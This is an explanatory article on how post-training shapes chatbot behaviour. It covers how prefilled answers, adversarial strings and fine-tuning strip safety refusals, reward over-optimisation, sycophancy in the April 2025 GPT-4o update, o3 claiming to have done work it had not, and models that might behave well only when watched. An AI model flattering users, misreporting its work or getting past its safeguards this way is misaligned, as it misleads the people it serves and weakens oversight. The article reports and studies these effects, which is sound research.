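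Other defences also lengthen the prompt a user needs to produce bad behaviour. A standing instruction to behave well adds length in proportion to its own. In a conversation, the model's polite replies become part of the prompt and count in favour of the well-behaved component, so the user has to write more. If the developer generates 100 answers and picks the best behaved, this adds less than one sentence at these values.

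The researchers tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters. Nobody can extract a component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and prompted the original chatbot with text from the copy. The original began to behave like the copy after a few sentences, roughly as many as the formula predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

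When Wolf and colleagues repeated the test on the base model, their estimate of d was only a fifth as large. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each hostile sentence has more effect. They leave this question open, and they used a substitute for the ill-behaved component to estimate d.

Any set of probabilities can be split into a mixture of two components, but critics can object to what the theorem requires of those components. The ill-behaved component must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and the two must remain distinguishable as the prompt grows, though a weaker result still holds if the difference fades slowly. A chatbot may not meet these conditions if it has trained on conversations in which the user is abusive and the assistant stays polite. Abuse from the user would then be about as likely under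 the well-behaved component as under the ill-behaved one, so it would hardly change the odds between them.

The theorem is also narrow. It covers the model's next sentence, not a long set of instructions, and assumes that each sentence has a true score for good behaviour. It applies to a model whose weights no longer change and does not cover a separate program that checks the output. A developer could in theory limit the length of prompts, but a limit of four sentences would make a chatbot almost useless.

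### Safety training in the first few words

Training can make a chatbot refuse nearly every harmful request while changing little more than how its answers begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two small open-weight chatbots, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with their base models. GPT-4 judged the answers to 330 harmful requests. The Llama chatbot began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chatbot began 96.7% with "I am unable".

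The researchers then started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, although neither base model had received safety training. The base models had learned in pretraining that a refusal is rarely followed by a set of instructions. Safety training can therefore get most of its measured benefit just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

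To see whether real training had produced this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the chatbots and their base models gave to each token of harmful answers. The difference was largest in the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training brings the first probability close to zero, the product is close to zero even if the second is still 1. But if anything gets the model past its first words, the second probability determines how likely it is to finish the harmful answer. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chatbot went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

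If graders preferred an answer that starts badly and then stops over one that carries on, the ideal solution would not have this weakness, because training would make stopping much more likely. Qi and colleagues explain why this doesn't happen. People who write example answers never begin to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own answers, and once the model almost always refuses from the first word, it hardly ever produces a bad beginning from which it could learn to recover.

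Their remedy was to write the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model saw up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to continue with the refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests with the chatbot's own earlier answers, so that it would stay useful. These are the shares of attempts that produced harmful answers from the Llama chatbot before and after:

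| Kind of attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a computer-generated string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changing how the program draws tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The chatbot lost little usefulness. Its answers won 49.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%. The new examples contained only supplied beginnings, so the improvement in the last two rows suggests that the chatbot learned something more general than resistance to one trick. It still gave harmful answers to nearly a fifth of the requests with computer-generated strings.

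Other training methods can also affect later parts of the answer. Kumar and colleagues trained models on clean pairs in order of difficulty and measured how strongly this suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Total suppression over the first 128 tokens was about three times that of ordinary training on the same pairs. Between tokens 20 and 100, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, it was 2.7 times as large.

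The model may continue a harmful answer even though it already contains the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal numbers separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as a harmful answer went on. This signal was weak at the words of the answer itself, but strong when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, where safety training has taught the model to decide whether to refuse.

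### How harmless training weakens refusals

Many companies let customers fine-tune a chatbot on their own data, and anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chatbot on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers on their test rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. Safety training had made harmful openings very unlikely, and the training penalty, −log p, is largest for unlikely tokens, so the updates acted most strongly on the opening tokens, which the protection depended on.

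Training on harmless data can have a milder form of the same effect. The Llama chatbot's rate of harmful answers rose to 23.4% after training to summarise conversations, 15.4% after training to write database queries, and 3.3% after training on school mathematics. The Gemma chatbot barely changed, with rates below 3% in all three cases, so the damage depends on the model as well as the data. Friedrich and colleagues had found a similar effect in image generators, where further training on attractive, safe pictures increased unsafe output.

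A recent explanation is that harmless examples teach the model to comply. In *DataShield* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues looked for two directions in the internal numbers of Llama 3 8B, another small chatbot. One separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other separates answers that comply from answers that refuse. The two directions were nearly unrelated in the model's middle layers. After fine-tuning on harmless examples, the model still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its internal numbers had moved well towards compliance.

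This makes sense if nearly every example in an ordinary instruction dataset shows an assistant doing as it was told. The analysis of internal numbers does not by itself prove that the shift causes the harmful answers, but Zhang and colleagues built a method on it that gives better evidence. They scored each harmless example by how far it would push the model towards compliance. In three models, training on the high-scoring examples damaged safety considerably, while training on the low-scoring ones largely preserved it. Long answers to open-ended questions tended to carry the most risk. An ordinary content filter would not catch the risky examples because they contain nothing harmful.

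Qi and colleagues instead tried protecting the opening words, by changing the fine-tuning penalty so that the model's probabilities for the first five tokens could not move far from their original values, while those for later tokens could change almost freely. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the Llama chatbot gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning in the same tests. After training on conversation summaries, the figure was 3.2% instead of 23.4%. The chatbot learned to summarise and write queries nearly as well as before, but its accuracy in mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A company that runs the fine-tuning for its customers can impose this constraint, but someone training downloaded weights can leave it out.

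### When there is nothing to reward

Reinforcement learning can also fail to make good answers likely, because it can strengthen a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one. In the formula for ideal training, an answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, and in practice an extremely rare answer barely becomes more likely.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show how this happens in a common method for training on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The size of the update for an attempt depends on its advantage:

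advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one attempt in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so the update favours the correct attempt. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers first have to make success more common, for example by showing the model worked solutions. Supervised fine-tuning does this for chatbots by giving the model examples of good refusals before any reward depends on them.

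If reinforcement learning can only amplify abilities that a model gained in pretraining, then a developer who keeps a dangerous ability out of pretraining does not need to worry that later training on harmless tasks will create it.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If training has only made the model more reliable, it should score higher than the original model at k = 1 and lose that advantage as k grows.

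Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also read the reasoning for 25 school mathematics problems that a base model solved in under 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, which showed that the model was not just guessing. Unlike reinforcement learning, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did extend what it could solve.

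Later measurements partly support this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, in its own training runs, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model failed before training and solved afterwards, and found that the untrained model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In another experiment in that paper, however, 2,000 more training steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and this gain was in the mathematics, not just in the layout of the answers.

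Evidence that training can add something comes mostly from tasks with several steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine a few numbers into a sum that reaches a target. The models could then handle sums with more numbers, and sums arranged in ways that had not appeared in training. In *KARL* (2026), researchers trained a model to search for information and use what it found. After three rounds, its best result from two attempts was better than the base model's best from sixteen. That is a large improvement in reliability, but sixteen attempts is a weak test of whether an ability is new, since some base models need far more to succeed.

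No number of attempts can fully settle whether training has expanded a model's capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve in unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this is almost impossible, because a language model gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, unless the sampling program discards the least likely ones. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually produce any solution. A more useful test is whether the base model succeeds often enough for people to notice, or for a success to occur during training and be rewarded.

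Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reconciles the results with a practical test. If a model sometimes produces a full solution, reinforcement learning amplifies it. If the model can do each step but never puts the steps together, the outcome depends on whether a complete solution ever turns up in training. If it lacks the steps, rewards alone give it little to build on. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (not the Yuan on the OpenAI team) in which models knew two functions, f and g, but had never seen them combined. Reinforcement learning taught them to compute f(g(x)), and the skill carried over to new settings. In Qu's own tests with three small models, some that could do every step reliably still failed to improve, because no complete solution turned up in training. With a modest number of worked combinations, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

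Cai and colleagues got a similar result on harder mathematics. They looked for problems that a model could not solve, or could barely solve, in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by half a point with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the stronger model's solutions supplied something new, the result does not show that rewards alone can create an ability.

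Rewards for partial progress can play the same role. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used artificial programming problems to control which procedures the base model knew. It found that giving credit for intermediate results before requiring a fully correct program was crucial for learning procedures the model had lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that reinforcement learning creates abilities when it is combined with search, interaction with the outside world or new information, because these change which answers the model can reach.

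Yue and colleagues' result therefore holds for the kind of training they tested, but it is a poor guide to the largest current models. They tested small models that were trained on fixed sets of problems and worked without tools. Companies now train models for longer, and as agents that run programs, read the results and try again. These conditions are the most likely to produce new abilities. Moonshot saw Kimi K3.1 Pro become better at exploiting software flaws during post-training, but its published results could not show whether the ability was new, because each test allowed only three attempts. For safety, a large rise in reliability can matter as much as a new ability, because an exploit is far more useful to an attacker if a model produces it every other time than if it does so once in ten thousand attempts. Training that combines known steps could also rebuild an ability that a data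 filter had removed.

### Two readings of RLHF

Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, users found many ways to get forbidden answers from it, some as simple as writing in an odd style. Critics concluded that RLHF does not give a company control over its model. OpenAI had clearly tried hard to prevent these answers and had no better method available.

Critics argue that penalising one offensive answer also discourages similar ones, but only so far, and that each halving of the failure rate may take thousands more examples. Even after ten halvings, a failure rate of 1% would still be about one in 100,000. Correcting one fault can also encourage another, since a model that loses reward for unhelpful answers may start to make things up. The critics accept that such training could become good enough for ordinary products, as most computer security is. But they think it fails where a single bad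 answer would be a disaster, or where a capable model behaves well only while someone is watching.

The mathematics supports the critics' claim that the failure rate approaches zero without reaching it, and experiments show that fine-tuning can quickly remove the protection. But training on a few hundred examples of recovering from a bad start also helped against other kinds of attack, so training does not have to fix each weakness separately. The critics' case would be much weaker if developers trained a model on some kinds of attack, let outsiders invent new ones, and found that almost none worked. It would also be weaker if refusals survived fine-tuning by people trying to remove them.

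Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, gave a more favourable account in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He never expected the simple version to be enough, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of a model's actions, and a model might behave well until it could do serious damage faster than anyone could correct it. He defended RLHF as a basic step researchers had to take before studying these harder problems. He argued that more ambitious proposals, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from expensive human judgements, and that it is hard to persuade people to work on the failures of a method nobody has built.

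Christiano answers several objections to RLHF. One is that it hides problems by removing their visible symptoms. He replies that researchers can still train models without it, and that it makes realistic examples of deeper problems easier to produce. Another is that it speeds up dangerous progress by making models more profitable. He replies that other methods work nearly as well and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway. Oliver Habryka disputed this in the comments. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at around $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought that training on good example conversations would have had much the same effect, and that ChatGPT mainly revealed abilities the public had not noticed.

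Christiano also expects plain RLHF to fail eventually, but the two sides disagree about whether people can improve it in time. He thinks it is an open question whether models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. In his view, the existing arguments make such deception plausible but cannot justify 90% confidence.

He also warns against treating progress in RLHF as progress in safety, and lists the further work that would justify it as a first step. This includes making failures rare in situations that developers cannot train on, and getting correct answers where people cannot easily judge them. OpenAI's rule-based rewards and safe completions are the general kind of improvement he hoped for, because they combine human and AI judgement to give better feedback. His case would weaken if such improvements kept making models more pleasant and useful while determined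 users still got harmful answers as often as before. It would weaken further if models that scored well in training behaved worse when nobody was grading them, and if this gap grew as models became more capable.

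## When the reward favours the wrong behaviour

If a bad answer scores higher than a good one, reinforcement learning makes the bad answer increasingly common as training continues. Developers can't avoid this risk entirely, because nobody can write down a formula for what people want. They instead reward something measurable, such as a reward model's prediction of labellers' choices, or users' thumbs-up clicks.

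### Better scores and worse answers

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in RLHF. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a chatbot to get high scores from one of the small models, and scored its answers with the large one as well.

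Both scores rose at first. As training continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score levelled off and then fell. The chatbot was earning more reward while giving worse answers, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained chatbot and the original, so that d measures how far training has moved it. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the true score closely followed

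true score = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model, and the original chatbot scores zero. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at a distance about 2.7 times as great. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for example, the true score reaches its maximum of about 1.4 at a distance of 2.7. By a distance of 7.4 the chatbot is no better than before training, although its reward is higher than ever.

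A simpler way to use a reward model is to generate n answers and keep the one it scores highest. The true score then follows d × (a − bd), which also rises and then falls. The researchers chose this formula after testing values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

Random errors in the reward model explain only part of the curve. When a program picks the highest-scoring answers, it picks some that are good and some that the reward model has overrated. If true quality and the errors are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of any gain in score that comes from better quality is the variance of the quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variance of the quality is three times that of the errors, three quarters of the gain is real. Quality would rise less than the score, but more reward would still always mean better answers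 on average.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better among those people compared, so the reward model learns to score length highly. Training then produces answers far longer than those, and the extra length stops helping. The researchers had seen InstructGPT-style models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

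Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat guessing. Larger chatbots gained less from the training, but their true scores peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. The KL penalty again did little more than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

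Their experiment leaves out another source of error, which is mistakes in human labels. The large reward model defined what was good, so its labels were correct by definition. A person may choose an answer that only looks right, and predicting people's ratings more accurately can't correct that mistake.

### How much the ratings can support

More ratings allow more training before quality falls, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the labellers and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derived, and then tested, a rule for the largest true improvement that a developer can get. It grows roughly in proportion to

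√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While K is small, letting the model move further improves its answers. Once K is well above log M, the comparisons contain too little information to guide any further movement, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 raises log M by only 6.2. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, it would grow by about 40%. Growth remained slow when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. The exact formula is less certain, because log M without the square root fitted the smallest reward models about as well. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a chatbot, and they used no human ratings.

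The problem also occurs when developers train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests a reason. It treats wordiness, flattery and made-up reasoning as complementary ways of raising a score without improving the answer, so a developer who blocks one leaves the others open.

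Even published test scores can reward length. Longer answers have more chances to meet the marking criteria of HealthBench, a test of medical answers. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's update to ChatGPT, OpenAI therefore subtracts about 3 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

### Why ratings favour agreement

Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reward training increases it. They start from the formula for ideal training, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when this factor is larger, on average, for answers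 that agree than for answers that correct the user.

A slight bias among labellers can therefore have a large effect. Suppose labellers choose the answer that agrees with a user's false belief 55% of the time. The best-fitting gap in reward is only 0.2. With β at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^2, or about 7.4. A model that agreed with such users 10% of the time before training would do so about 45% of the time afterwards. If the model almost never agreed with them before training, it would still rarely do so afterwards.

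Because the factor is exponential, a few answers with very high scores can also outweigh many ordinary ones. A reward model could score corrections higher on average and still increase sycophancy under strong optimisation, if it gave its highest scores to a few charming answers that agree with the user.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or an objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they generated more answers to choose from,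 sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest. The same optimisation therefore makes a model more truthful when the reward favours correcting the user's mistake.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. They did not train a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs a program that reliably detects agreement, and agreement is hard to detect when an answer endorses a belief only by what it leaves out. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the model will learn to exploit them during training.

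They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer. Someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it, but an independent labeller may not hold that belief. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are rating answers to their own prompts, whereas InstructGPT's labellers mostly rated answers to other people's.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

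On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by Friday it had reached all of ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people. It also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably favoured agreeable answers.

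Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A user asks whether to put their savings into a doubtful business. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average:

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 46% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
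| 60% | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once user ratings carry more than about 46% of the weight in the reward. Below that point, raising their weight seems harmless because the honest answer still scores higher.

Changes that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose that the weight on user ratings starts at 20%, and one team raises it to 40%. The honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one, by 0.68 to 0.60. Another team keeps the weight at 20% but makes a change that raises the flattering answer's main score from 0.4 to 0.55. The honest answer still scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.62. If the company adopts both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, which testing each change alone would not have revealed.

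OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. The model did well on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while sycophancy also affects users who mean no harm.

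OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back a model with good results. It released the model because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The test was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on users' approval. If the model had learned to win approval in a harmful way, that would have looked like an improvement in the test.

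By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company described it as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The thumbs-up reward may not have been the main cause. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it generally.

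Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let volunteers try some models early, and to give more weight to its testers' judgement. Problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also planned to base feedback more on users' long-term satisfaction. According to Fortune (2025), outside experts thought small fixes might help, but fully solving the problem would take larger changes to how companies train models.

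### Measuring sycophancy after GPT-4o

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, and made the score part of the reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less common in gpt-5-main than in GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

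The test scores may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI had trained the models on a similar score, and over-optimisation can raise such a score more than it improves the behaviour. The live results are better evidence because they come from a random sample of real responses. However, if OpenAI used the same grader for training and for the live results, any problem the grader failed to detect in training would also be missing from the live results.

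Training can teach a model to make false claims as well as to flatter, because a false claim that fools the grader earns as much reward as a true one. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes claimed to have done things it had not. For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI set up tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting it. When testers removed the images from questions about images, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. The rates were 61% and 11% with broken browsing tools, and 47% and 17% in programming tasks with a hidden obstacle. The two models also differed in other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement.

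Later safety reports cover more of the harms that an overly agreeable model may cause. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The card for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 gives no separate score for sycophancy. The closest figures come from long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. On emotional dependence, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages followed OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant. On self-harm, the share fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, which was significant.

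OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in any of these areas when it tested the model on live traffic. It is still investigating why the two kinds of test disagree. These figures can't replace a sycophancy score, because a model can discourage emotional dependence and still praise a user's bad plan.

Outside researchers found high rates of sycophancy across the industry. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave real requests for personal advice to 11 models from several companies, including OpenAI. People who answered the same requests approved of the writer's behaviour 39% of the time. The models approved 49 percentage points more often on average, and one of Meta's Llama models approved 94% of the time.

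Agreeing with someone isn't always sycophantic, so cases where most people disagree with the writer are more informative. The researchers took about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and kept only those in which most commenters had said yes. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. They also justified 47% of harmful or illegal actions.

Another Stanford project tracked the known weaknesses of language models over time. According to Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, nearly half of those weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. For example, the newest models almost never invent references. Three weaknesses grew stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user. This makes it hard to argue that sycophancy was a single mistake that OpenAI corrected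 in 2025. The finding is still compatible with the fall in sycophancy that OpenAI measured between GPT-4o and GPT-5, since a trend across many models can differ from a comparison of two.

### How the goblins spread

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional style of conversation.

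OpenAI noticed it in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in their check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming, but use of the words rose further with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

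ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor who avoided taking serious subjects too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions could explain some of this playfulness, but not why the habit had grown from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers containing these words. Nobody had intended to reward the words themselves, but they happened to appear in the kind of writing that this reward scored highly.

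OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The same weights produce every style, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. Developers rely on this effect when they train a model to refuse, but here it spread a behaviour they didn't want.

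The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often save answers from reinforcement learning and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its answers may then be used in later rounds of training. OpenAI found many examples containing the two words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal habits, but that most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

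OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex for GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning them.

The GPT-5.5 result fits the idea that reused answers carried the habit forward, but doesn't prove it. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so its own training may have included the faulty reward. OpenAI would have to train one version without the reused answers and another without the reward to separate their effects.

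When developers reuse a model's answers as training data, filtering and reinforcement learning depend on each other. A developer may carefully filter text from the web and then add answers written by a model with a bad habit. GPT-6 Astra's training data includes text from earlier models, which can introduce bad habits in the same way. Removing a faulty reward corrects only future training, so the developer must also find the text that the reward has already influenced.

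### Harmless quirks and harmful habits

A stray mention of goblins does little harm, and OpenAI published a command for Codex users who wanted to remove the instruction against them. Sycophancy, however, can change what people do. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, which Lee also describes, one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants still trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again.

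User ratings are a poor defence against sycophancy. Ordinary feedback could expose GPT-5.1's odd manner because users noticed it and complained. But people who enjoy flattery will tend to rate it highly, and a company that trains on those ratings will get more of it. The ratings also leave out other people affected by the flattery, such as someone who never receives an apology because the chatbot told the user they had done nothing wrong.

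Flattery is also harder to count and remove than the goblins were. Once OpenAI suspected a problem with goblins, it could search for the words in live traffic, training runs and old data. A word search can't identify flattery, because "that's a great idea" is sycophantic only if the idea is bad. A grader has to judge the idea as well as the answer, and its mistakes become part of the next reward.

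## Steering and editing image generators after training

OpenAI has published no account of training DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3 on human ratings the way it trained ChatGPT. Its documented controls on the finished DALL-E 3 model mostly change the user's prompt, block requests and images, or steer an image away from sexual content while the model is generating it. Other researchers have trained image generators on people's preferences, or edited finished models so that certain prompts stop working.

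### Human feedback in DALL-E

People labelled images for DALL-E 2's training filters, and early users reported bad results. By May 2022 these users had made more than 3 million images, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that the company used what it learned to improve the text filters around the model.

In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues describe evaluating DALL-E 3 by showing people two pictures made from the same caption. They asked which picture fitted the caption better, which the person would rather see, or which had more coherent objects. InstructGPT's reward model learned from similar comparisons, but Betker and colleagues report using theirs only to compare finished models. Their paper leaves out most details of DALL-E 3's training, so the model may have been trained on preferences too. However, OpenAI wrote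 in the October 2023 system card that it hoped to borrow techniques from work on text models "in future models", which suggests that it had not yet done so.

DALL-E 3 became better at following instructions largely through better training captions. Captions on the web are often useless for training. For example, the caption for one picture of a bathtub gave only the name of a plumbing shop's website. Betker and colleagues trained a model to write long, detailed descriptions of images, and used its descriptions for 95% of DALL-E 3's training captions.

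Less is known about the image generator in GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) mentions "aggressive post-training" but does not explain it. The credits list Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, as an adviser on human data, so people's examples or judgements probably played some part. OpenAI has not said whether it used them to train a reward model.

### Training other image models on preferences

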